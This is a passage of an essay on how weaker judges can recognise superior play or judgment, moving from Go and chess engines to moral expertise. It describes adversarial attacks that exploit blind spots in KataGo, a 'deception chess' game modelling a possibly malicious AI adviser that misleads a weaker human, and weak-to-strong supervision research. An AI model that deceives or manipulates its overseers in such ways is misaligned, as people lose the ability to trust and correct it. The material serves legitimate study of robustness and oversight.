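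Early human study of the new moves seemed to support them, and Wu consulted Michael Redmond. But Wu said that the solution might not be right. KataGo was badly overconfident or underconfident in some lines, and further training might find other moves. Shih and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that attempts to analyse the problem with such engines had still not given definitive results. KataGo changed the best available estimate, but its judgment could itself be overturned, unlike the proof that overturned the old verdict on two bishops against a knight.

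### Weak players who beat superhuman engines

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that game results leave some doubt about the engines' general strength. They trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. When choosing a move, it could use KataGo's network to predict the reply.

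The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by inducing it to pass too early, so that the game ended while KataGo was behind on the official count. The researchers then blocked premature passing and trained a new adversary with less than a seventh of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, and 72% at ten million visits.

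This adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. This estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

A person can learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone.

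No set of Elo ratings fits these results. A score of 97% implies that the adversary is about 620 points stronger than KataGo, but KataGo is far stronger than any amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary. A rating is a good summary of a player's results against opponents who are trying to play well in general. KataGo's millions of ordinary games gave no information about how it would do against an opponent looking for one particular weakness.

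KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The new networks soon beat the original adversary consistently, but the researchers could train it further and start winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later networks:

| Source | KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
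|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2023, defended | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Tseng and colleagues | December 2023, defended | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Tseng and colleagues | December 2023, defended | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Tseng and colleagues | May 2024, defended | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

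The amounts of search differ, so the percentages don't form a trend. In the two-stone gift attack, KataGo pointlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. Its play relies on taking one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture.

Tseng and colleagues tried two more defences. They first trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended KataGo, beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits. They also built an engine on a different kind of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the problem, but the ring attack beat that engine too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. An engine that trains only against itself faces an opponent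 with the same blind spots, so nothing in its training shows it that the ring is in danger. Wu had raised a similar suspicion in a 2019 report on the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem, which listed unusual shapes among the known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman engines.

The defences helped somewhat. Later adversaries needed more training for each percentage point of win rate, and they won less often when KataGo searched more. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks take too much computation to be practical. Steering a game into these positions also takes deliberate effort. Move 37 arose in a quiet position from an ordinary game, the kind on which KataGo has a long track record, so the ring attack is only a weak reason to doubt KataGo's support for that move.

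But the attack is a strong reason not to assume that an engine's 99% win estimate is 99% reliable in every position. Results against ordinary opponents establish beyond reasonable doubt that engines are stronger than humans, as the 60–0 run had already done. They establish that a particular evaluation is good only if the position resembles the ones behind those results, and people can seldom be sure that it does. A proof would remove the doubt, but the positions that experts argue about are usually too complicated to prove. Playing thousands of games could test a single move, but most disagreements aren't worth the trouble. So when Shin Jin-seo tells viewers that KataGo has the wrong move, his record against the engine is a reason to bet on KataGo, but it cannot show that he is mistaken.

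## Telling better play from worse without playing the game out

The case for betting on KataGo depends on finished games with counted scores. Suppose nobody may finish a game of Go or see a score. Players may still set up positions, place stones, stop after a hundred moves and talk for as long as they like. AlphaGo's assessment of who is ahead in a position differs from a confident amateur's, and an observer who plays only a little has to decide which of them understands Go better.

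AlphaGo has to enter this world already trained, because it learned to evaluate positions from the results of games.

### The clues that remain

Some judgments can still be checked independently, because players capture stones long before a game ends. If AlphaGo evaluates a white group in the corner as dead and the amateur thinks it will live, they can play out the corner and see whether Black captures it. An amateur who calculates badly will lose most of these disputes, however confident he sounds. But this check works only for local questions. A capture wouldn't show whether AlphaGo's stone on the fifth line was well placed, and engines are furthest ahead of people in quiet positions like that one.

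The observer could also look for contradictions. Let $V(s)$ be a player's estimate of the winning chance for whoever moves next in position $s$. One side's chance is whatever the other side's is not, so the estimates should satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[1 - V(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. An amateur will often break this rule. He may say that Black is ahead at move 40, approve of the next twenty moves by both sides, and then say that White is ahead. AlphaGo would break it less often, though it did so badly in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, when its estimate collapsed within a few moves.

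A weak player can pass this test by answering 50% to every question, since $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. That answer fails in ordinary Go because the rules fix $V$ at 0 or 1 in every finished position, and working back from there leaves only one solution. Without the score, the equation has many solutions, including some that require no knowledge of Go. So contradictions are evidence against a player, but their absence is only weak evidence of skill.

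Knowing what people play is different from knowing what they should play, so a player can predict an opponent's replies well without being strong. Prediction seems harder to fake because the opponent chooses the replies, but a weak player with a large collection of games could look up the usual ones. Few amateurs could predict moves as well as AlphaGo's first policy network, yet the self-play training that made that network stronger did not reward it for guessing human moves.

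Explanations are the easiest sign of good play to fake. Fan Hui said that move 37 joined Black's earlier stones into a network. An amateur could say the same of almost any stone near the middle of the board, and the observer could not tell the good remark from the empty one.

The observer might look instead at whose pupils improve. Without results, though, improvement can only mean winning more of the local fights or agreeing more with the teacher, and a charlatan's pupils come to agree with him too. Even when results are known, the strongest player may not give the most useful advice. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compared the engine's best move with advice that took account of how the player would probably continue. In simulations and in a trial with human chess players, the tailored advice worked better when players got it only occasionally, especially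 for weak and middling players. The advantage shrank as advice became more frequent. A possible reason, based on *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), is that an engine's high evaluation of a move often depends on a precise series of follow-up moves that most people cannot find. An amateur who recommends moves his pupils can follow up might therefore help them improve faster than AlphaGo would.

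No experiment can abolish the score, but an experimenter can hide the answer from the judge and then see how the judge does.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players do not, and tried to teach them to people. On the way to its answer, AlphaZero's network turns a position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction $v$ among these numbers, and searched for such directions in three stages:

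1. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rejected. They then looked for the simplest $v$ for which $v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^-$ at every step $t$, where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's numbers in the preferred and rejected lines. A direction like this marks something that AlphaZero's plan increases.
2. They kept a direction only if it was teachable, meaning that a second program played such positions better after training on examples of it.
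3. They kept it only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which they took as a sign that it was new to people.

From each surviving direction, the researchers obtained a set of chess positions in which AlphaZero followed the same idea, and they used these as puzzles for four grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same ideas. The researchers gave no explanation in words and did not tell the players which puzzles shared an idea.

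| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 ideas taught, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because 13 whole-number changes with that pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain is still more than two and a half times as large as that, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is a good deal weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

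Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The researchers concede that the lessons may only have primed the players to look for odd moves, though they think this is less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero played it to g5 first and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The detour appears to waste time, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

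The study provides less evidence about whether the grandmasters could have recognized AlphaZero's superiority for themselves. Answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how often the players agreed with it. The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", but the engine's fame may have influenced their praise. To test recognition, the researchers could have mixed in plausible plans from a much weaker program, under the same label, and checked whether the grandmasters admired those less.

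### Advisers who lie

Members of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety, have tried something closer to that test. *Deception chess*, LordWilmgaddark's call for players on Chess.com, describes the rules. An inexperienced player faces a medium-strength engine and gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom are secretly trying to make the player lose. The organizers meant the game to model a person doing AI research with help from an AI system that may be malicious.

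In the first game the player, Alex, was very roughly 700 rating points weaker than the advisers. Alex won, but afterwards thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The honest adviser had recommended an active queen move. A liar warned that the queen might get trapped and proposed a quieter square, and Alex believed the liar. An engine later rated the quieter move as the best one on the board, so the liar had tried to do harm but had not played well enough to succeed.

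Later in the same game the honest adviser proposed a pawn sacrifice that led to a simple winning endgame. Everyone found it suspicious, and Alex played something else. Afterwards the adviser wondered whether it would have been better to hold back sound moves that looked wrong. An adviser who does that gains trust by giving worse advice. The liars had spent the first half of the game suggesting mostly good moves.

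The second player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were much stronger than Alex's. On move 22 he could take a rook with his knight. One liar recommended it, but the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. With time running out, Max took the rook, lost his queen on the next move and was checkmated on move 34. Max, who had not understood that there were two liars, said afterwards that he was sure the honest adviser had been lying.

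The organizer noticed that a wider gap in skill helped the liars. Max could not follow a line of play for more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. The honest adviser found it hard to show why his principles applied better than the others'. The blunder was an exception. Max could have seen from a short line that he was losing his queen, but he had no time to look at it.

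Two games against different opponents cannot establish a trend, and confusion over chess notation and a lack of time also hurt Max. One commenter replied that such confusion belongs in the experiment, because people who rely on AI advice will be confused too. Another pointed out that the players could judge the advisers by how their earlier suggestions turned out, so the games still supplied some of the feedback that the thought experiment removes. The second commenter suggested using single decisions on which strong players agree and weak players do not.

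A person choosing between honest advisers of unequal strength faces a similar difficulty. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, an essay on contests in which people may consult chess programs, describes its author's initial doubt that weak humans could help strong computers. A human can choose between two programs when they disagree, which amounts to judging one of them wrong. A weak judge may lean towards the weaker program, because its choices look more like his own. Riis raised the same problem when he argued that Crafty would overrate players who shared its mistakes.

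### Weak supervisors and strong students

A human judge brings ambition, fatigue and a clock to the board. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed these by using a small AI model as the judge. Working at OpenAI, they wanted to know whether people could train systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on chess puzzles with the correct answers, had it answer new puzzles, and then trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included. For comparison they also trained the large model on the true answers. Their measure was

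$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each term is a share of puzzles solved and the ceiling is the large model trained on true answers. In a made-up case, a supervisor solves 30%, its student 40% and the ceiling model 70%, so the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

A student can outdo its supervisor because it has already learned a good deal of chess from its training text, and the supervisor's answers mainly show it what to do with that knowledge. But on chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, while those close in size to their supervisors could recover more than 40%. For a given supervisor, the share recovered fell as the student got larger, whereas on language tasks it rose.

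Burns and colleagues then increased model size in smaller steps. The small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still, with two intermediate models before the largest. This worked clearly better on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all when models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

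The experimenters could tell where the method worked because they had the true answers, which they checked against many times while developing their methods. A supervisor without the answers would have seen only that its student disagreed with it, and could not have told whether the student had surpassed it or learned the wrong thing. The student models' training data also included writing about strong human play, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, so the models already had the knowledge to draw out, but no human writing could have supplied chess ideas that no human has had.

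Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) narrowed the gap further in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to estimate from a weak model's internal numbers whether the model's answer was right, then discarded the low-scoring answers and trained a stronger model on the rest. On chess puzzles, 95% of the answers they kept were correct. Across chess, mathematics and general knowledge, stronger models trained this way came close to those trained on true answers, and sometimes did better.

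The network used to decide what to trust was trained on puzzles with known solutions, and in the chess test those puzzles came from the same collection as the ones it was then tested on. It became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one kind of task, such as general-knowledge questions, and applied it to another, such as chess. Their result helps people who can check some answers and want to extend that knowledge to similar questions, but it offers much less to the observer in the world without scores, who has no checked answers about who is ahead.

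### Whether an explanation could be enough

In these experiments, learners received the better judgment as bare answers or brief arguments. Many people hope a full explanation would do more, letting anyone willing to study see for themselves why a strange move is good. One LessWrong user with no Go experience offered up to $100 for such an explanation of move 37 and proposed a strict test. After studying the explanation, the reader should be able to look at several similar boards, say which ones a move like this would be good on, find the right point and give the reason.

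David Wu, KataGo's developer, was replying to this user when he said, as described earlier, that the move rests on an intuition nobody can usefully put into words. He added that if today's professionals would feel differently about such a move, it is mostly because practice and feedback with engines have shaped their intuition, without giving them reasons they could state. He doesn't think this is unique to machines. Top professionals also find moves by intuition that most strong amateurs would not consider.

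Evidence from inside a chess network fits his view. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested how well human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be read from the internal numbers of a network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers, which process the position first, but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play. The concepts may still be there in a form that is harder to read, so the finding doesn't prove that the network thinks in ways people cannot follow. But a fluent explanation of its move in terms of central control could easily be wrong about what produced the move.

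The grandmasters' puzzles are a case where explanation works. A player who doubts the bishop's detour to g5 can analyse the position twice, once with Black's pawn on h6 and once with it on h7. The explanation leads to a concrete difference that a strong player can verify without trusting AlphaZero. By contrast, according to Wu, a professional could follow every likely continuation of move 37 and still not know whether the resulting shapes favor Black. An explanation of that move ends in another evaluation, which the listener either shares or accepts on trust.

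For this reason, Schut and colleagues taught by example instead of with words, which is also how Wu thinks professionals learned from engines. Intuitions can therefore pass from an engine to a person without explanation. But a pupil can learn a bad intuition the same way, and in the world without scores neither the pupil nor the teacher would find out.

### The commander's choice

The philosopher Simpson calls advice of this kind "unpredictable brilliance" and asks what a military commander should do with it. In his example, an AI system recommends sending a tank into a town where an officer would normally send infantry, because infantry can ambush tanks at close quarters. The system may have inferred that there are hardly any enemy infantry nearby, and that a fast tank could drive the enemy from the far side of town before they finish fortifying a bridge. But the commander may not be able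 to see these reasons.

If she follows the system and it is wrong, she may lose the bridge and the crew. If she follows her own judgment, she can defend the decision by the accepted principles of her profession, but she may give up a decisive advantage. Simpson argues that she has only the system's general reliability to go on. She cannot assess this plan on its merits, because it is a bad plan by the standards she would use.

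She would have trained with the system, so she would know its track record. Simpson accepts that this helps, but points out that nobody trains against the real enemy, who will also adapt once the fighting starts. The attacks on KataGo are evidence for his point, because nothing in its ordinary games suggested it was vulnerable to them. It would help if the system could indicate when its analysis was unreliable. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of research on chess, researchers have studied confidence and reliance on advice much less in chess programs than in human players.

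Simpson answers that if the commander uses the system as instructed, the blame for a bad outcome falls mainly on the institutions that tested and approved it, and possibly on nobody. He also argues that if a military knows that the system's plans achieve its aims better and at lower risk, commanders have a duty to follow them. In his view, a patient may refuse a treatment that nobody can explain, because the risk is the patient's own, but a commander is deciding about other people's lives and may not accept worse results for the sake of a plan she understands.

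This duty depends on what the military knows, and the system's overall reliability may be the wrong thing to know. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 look sensible to the commander and 10 look wrong. If it is right about 88 of the first group and 2 of the second, it is right 90% of the time, but she should follow her own judgment when she disagrees with it, because it is right in only a fifth of those cases. If it is right about 80 of the first group and all 10 of the second, it is still right 90% of the time, but she should always defer to it when they disagree.

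To know which case she was in, she would need a record of past disagreements and who was right. Exercises could supply part of that record. Real operations would add less than she might expect, because a commander who chooses one plan never sees how the other would have turned out.

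## The argument that ethics has no comparable check

Simpson's commander could in principle compile a record of past disagreements, because everyone would agree on whether her troops took the bridge. It is harder to say what a record of past moral disagreements would contain. An influential account of how people choose between experts explains what such records are for, though it does not deal with ethics in particular.

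Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice, someone with no opinions about a subject or no confidence in them, who hears two experts contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence that could help the novice choose:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including degrees and licences
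- their interests and biases
- their track records

He thinks track records may be the best of these. But a novice can't check an expert's past answers without knowing the right ones, and anyone who knows the right ones doesn't seem to need the expert.

### What a novice can check

Goldman's solution is that anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only an expert can judge today. He calls a claim esoteric for people who can't tell whether it is true and exoteric for people who can. A prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 is esoteric for almost everyone today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that date will be able to check it. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't, and a novice can work this out without learning any astronomy. Similarly, a car owner who could never have diagnosed a fault can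 see that the car runs after the repair. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the expert had thousands of possible answers to choose from.

The result of a game fits this description. At move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, hardly anyone could tell who would win, and by the end everybody knew. The claim that move 37 was a good move never became exoteric in this way, since the result of one game is weak evidence about a single move. Novices believe the claim because they trust KataGo, and they trust KataGo because engines like it win. Goldman allows trust to extend in this way. Once people have verified a few experts by their track records, those experts can train others and vouch for them.

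Without track records, the other kinds of evidence are weaker. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, that is some sign of greater knowledge, but a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Experts' interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A conflict of interest gives a novice a reason to discount some experts, but an expert with nothing to gain can still be wrong.

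Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two particular experts believe it. Goldman uses Bayes's rule to show how far their agreement should move a novice. The novice should multiply the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

The first fraction is the effect of the first expert's opinion. If the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and the disciple's agreement adds nothing, however reliable the first expert is. Agreement also adds nothing if the second expert follows the first 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. It adds weight only if the second expert would sometimes have noticed the first one's mistake. Leela Zero did not notice AlphaGo's mistake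 in replying to Lee's wedge, and repeated it.

### The argument in four steps

Many philosophers suspect that this kind of verification isn't available in ethics. Their reasons combine into a short argument:

1. To recognize someone as a better judge than yourself, you need either an independent check on their judgments or the ability to assess their reasons.
2. Ethics has no outcome that all parties accept as settling who was right.
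3. Assessing moral reasons takes moral judgment, which is the ability in question.
4. So nobody can recognize superior moral judgment as superior.

Goldman traces the requirement in the first step to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Michael Cholbi gave the moral version its name in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). He argues that moral experts don't need other people's expertise, while everyone else knows too little to tell whether an adviser's answer to a complex moral question is correct. Cholbi thinks this problem is insurmountable whether or not moral experts exist. He also suggests that real experts must feel moved to follow their own advice, but adds that this would not give other people a usable test.

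Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that ethics has no agreed outcome to check judgments against. She told Pierson and Gibert, in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that she can rank weather apps by going outside, and shoemakers by whether their shoes are comfortable and last. She then compared Peter Singer, a utilitarian who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences, especially for suffering, with Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant and reaches different answers. McGrath sees nothing like the weather that would show which of them is more reliable. She thinks people can only use their own moral judgment, which isn't an independent check.

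She thinks ethics gets some feedback. Unrest in a society, for instance, is some evidence that it is unjust. But this evidence is noisy, because a cruel government can keep a country quiet for a long time and peaceful reforms can provoke riots. To measure how noisy it is, we would first need to know which societies are unjust.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls such subjects cognitive islands, where it takes expertise to evaluate the experts. A subject is an island if non-experts cannot test expertise in it, either directly or through a connected subject. Many subjects can be tested only through such a connection. Few people can judge a theory in physics, for example, but physicists' theories help engineers build machines, and anyone can see whether a machine works. Nguyen gives morality and aesthetics as plausible examples of islands. The opening in Go would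 also have been an island if nobody had ever finished a game, because there would have been no results to judge it by.

*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) gives the fullest support for the claim about moral reasons. Physicists can disagree about deep theory and still deserve trust, because their rival theories make the same successful predictions and everyone accepts the observations. In ethics, the closest thing to an observation is a judgment about a case, such as whether a doctor may help a dying patient to die sooner. People test moral theories against such judgments, but they often disagree about the judgments themselves, and someone who consults a moral expert wants to know, in part, which judgments to make.

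The philosopher Adam Elga shows how far this can go with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann could ask which of them is generally the better judge of such questions, but they also disagree about most of the related ones, such as whether rights are central to ethics. Each thinks the other is wrong about those too. If they put aside everything in dispute to find neutral ground, too little is left to determine who is more likely to be right. Riis complained that using Crafty as the judge guaranteed that Crafty would be rated the best player, and Ann and Beth likewise each judge the other by their own views.

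The argument has two weaknesses. First, an independent check could be good evidence even if some people refused to accept it. Second, a person's moral judgment might be good enough to identify a better judge without being as good as that judge's.

### How much a fair judge can do

The credentials problem divides people into experts and non-experts, but most people are neither helpless nor expert. Cholbi himself says nearly everyone knows of the moral presumptions against deceiving or injuring people and in favor of keeping promises. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that someone who judges some moral questions well could use them to find a reliable adviser, and then rely on that adviser for other moral questions.

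Guid and Bratko's defence of Crafty rested on the same idea, and their formula applies here, again assuming that mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, an adviser who is right with probability $p$ and a listener who is right with probability $q$ agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The table shows how often three listeners would agree with a good adviser, who is right 95% of the time, and with a mediocre one, who is right 75% of the time.

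| Listener is right | Agrees with the good adviser | Agrees with the mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 77% | 65% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 41% | 45% |

A listener who is right 80% of the time marks many of the good adviser's correct answers as wrong but still ranks the advisers in the right order. By the formula used earlier for testing a single Go move, the listener would need to ask each adviser about 220 questions to tell them apart reliably. A listener who does no better than chance learns nothing from agreement, and one who does worse than chance prefers the worse adviser. Nguyen warns that this last case can produce "runaway echo chambers", in which people choose bad experts because of their own mistakes, and the experts then reinforce those mistakes. But Nguyen rejects the view that people on a cognitive island can never find good advice.

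Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that ordinary people do better than chance on moral questions, and that they already recognize their later selves as better judges when they have prepared. Before deciding how much to give to charity, a person may gather facts, weigh considerations, look for bias and talk to people they respect. They do this because they expect it to improve their judgment, and afterwards they can often say what their first reaction missed. Lohmar extends the point to moral philosophers, who have far more time for such preparation, know the arguments others have made and have colleagues who attack their conclusions.

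McGrath doubts that such advantages make philosophers reliable. She notes that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would meet most of the criteria Singer has proposed for moral expertise, and that professors who meet them all still contradict each other. When philosophers split evenly over a yes-or-no question, half of them are right, which is no better than chance. They could still be better than other people on questions where they mostly agree. Lohmar's example of the later self is more persuasive, because it compares the same person before and after thinking about a question, and that person can point to the improvements.

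The main weakness of the reply from partial competence is the one Riis found in the defence of Crafty, since people who grew up in the same society often make the same moral mistakes. If nearly everyone is wrong about a question, they will rate an adviser who shares the error above one who doesn't. People with partial competence can therefore identify advisers who are reliable on familiar questions, but they are worse at identifying those who are reliable where the accepted view is wrong, which is where a superior judge would have the most to teach.

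### Checking the facts and agreeing on a goal

Many apparent disagreements about morality are about facts, which people can check. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* reports that ethicists who advise hospitals agree on much, including that a patient capable of making decisions may refuse any treatment. The uncertainty is often about whether a particular patient is capable, whether an old document still reflects the patient's wishes, or whether the patient is in pain.

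McGrath separates deference on such points from what she calls pure moral deference. Students who accept a history professor's word about which Nazi was the worst are relying on the professor's knowledge of what each man did, and the professor can build a track record on historical claims. Pure moral deference would be accepting someone's verdict on factory farming after learning everything they know about it, only because their moral judgment seems better. Frequent factual errors are a good reason to distrust an adviser's moral verdicts too, but an adviser who always gets the facts right may still weigh them badly.

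A more ambitious proposal is to agree on a goal first and then score advisers by how well their advice achieves it. Go works like this, because the rules define winning and all players accept them. Suppose a health service asks two advisers how to spend its budget, and agrees to score them by the years of healthy life their plans produce. One plan adds 100 years, mostly for people who are already fairly healthy. The other adds 70 years for the sickest patients. The first adviser wins if all years count equally, but if a year for the sickest counts one and a half times as much, the second wins by 105 to 100. The score depends on how much priority the sickest deserve, which is a moral question that measuring the plans' results doesn't answer.

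Some people would reject scoring altogether. If a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, counting lives favors the killing. Someone who believes we may not do certain things to people, even for a better total, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it determines whether the killing is right. Cho Chikun could likewise have accepted the solver's proof that a group lives and still preferred his own move, which kept more territory.

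Scoring can still be useful where people share a goal. If both advisers in the health service want to reduce deaths in childbirth, the results will show who knows better how to do that, and knowing how to achieve good ends is part of good judgment. But moral advisers who are far ahead of everyone else would presumably also disagree with people about which ends are good.

### Whether "superior" means anything

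If no moral claim is true, it is unclear in what sense one person's moral judgment could be better than another's, so there may be nothing to recognize. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defines moral realism as four claims together: we should take moral language literally, moral statements express beliefs, some of those statements are true, and these truths do not depend on minds or language. Anti-realists reject at least one of the four.

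For a moral realist, a better judge is someone who more often believes the moral truth, whether or not anyone can confirm that they do. Decades before any computer showed it, Friedrich Amelung was right that a rook and bishop beat two knights. Realists therefore see the credentials problem as a problem of evidence. It troubles them more than anyone else because they believe there are very important moral truths but have no obvious way to find the people who know them.

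McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) poses a puzzle for realists. People routinely defer to physicists, so if morality is like physics, it is odd that they find moral deference suspicious. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than oneself, is suspicious on any subject. McGrath gives a similar example. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be strange for one to take the other's word that it is raining. If the credentials problem is real, it helps explain why people treat each other as moral peers, since nobody can show that they are better placed to judge.

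Anti-realists give several answers, which depend on what they put in place of independent moral truth:

- **Error theorists** hold that no moral claim is true. Nobody can then have superior moral judgment, and the conclusion that nobody can recognize it is correct but uninteresting.
- **Constructivists** hold that moral truths come from a procedure of reasoning. One such procedure asks whether everyone could act on the principle you are acting on. If everyone broke promises whenever it was convenient, promises would mean nothing, so that principle fails. McGrath replies that some people would carry out the procedure better than others, so there could still be experts. Other constructivists could check their steps, much as one checks a proof, but utilitarians would not accept that it was the right procedure.
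- **Relativists** hold that moral truth depends on the values of a person or culture. For them, a superior judge works out better than you can what your own values imply. Howell describes a believer who asks a priest whether to lie to parents who want to know if they were good parents. The believer values both honesty and honoring one's parents, and the priest is better at weighing them.
- **Expressivists** hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as a plan to act in a certain way, instead of a belief. Many of them have worked hard to explain why people nevertheless argue as if there were right answers. They can call someone a better judge, but in doing so they endorse that person's way of judging, and they would not expect a neutral test to confirm it.

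Relativism makes superior moral judgment easiest to recognize, since you can compare the advice with your own values. But if moral truth depends on what a culture accepts, a reformer who condemns one of its basic practices is wrong by definition, unless the practice conflicts with something else the culture accepts. The argument that nobody can recognize superior moral judgment therefore matters most if there are moral truths that a whole society could have missed.

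### The moral counterpart of move 37

Suppose a widow with two grown children has consulted the same moral adviser for years and found the advice good. When she is making her will, the adviser tells her that leaving her money to her children is gravely wrong while strangers are dying for lack of it. Nearly everyone accepts leaving money to one's children, and many would call it a duty. Like move 37, the verdict goes against what experienced people believe and comes from a source with a good record on ordinary questions.

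The widow has a good reason to doubt it. McGrath points out that when many otherwise good people do something, this is evidence that it isn't wrong, and that would-be reformers have to overcome this evidence even when they are right. Suppose the widow thinks there is a 2% chance that a practice so widely accepted is gravely wrong, and that the adviser answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the adviser is right about the will is

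$$\frac{0.02\times 0.95}{0.02\times 0.95+0.98\times 0.05}=0.28$$

She should still think the adviser is probably mistaken. Go experts who thought move 37 was a mistake could have reasoned the same way, and they would have been reasonable even though the move was sound.

If a second adviser, equally reliable and completely independent, reaches the same verdict, the chance rises to 88%. It stays at 28% if the second adviser learned ethics from the first and simply repeats what the first one says. Goldman's point also applies to the many people who accept the practice. If most of them have never thought about it and do as their parents did, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and 2% may be too low. The widow can check whether people who have examined the question carefully are as confident as those who haven't.

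In Seoul, the rest of the game helped test the competing opinions about move 37. Several things might provide a similar check in ethics.

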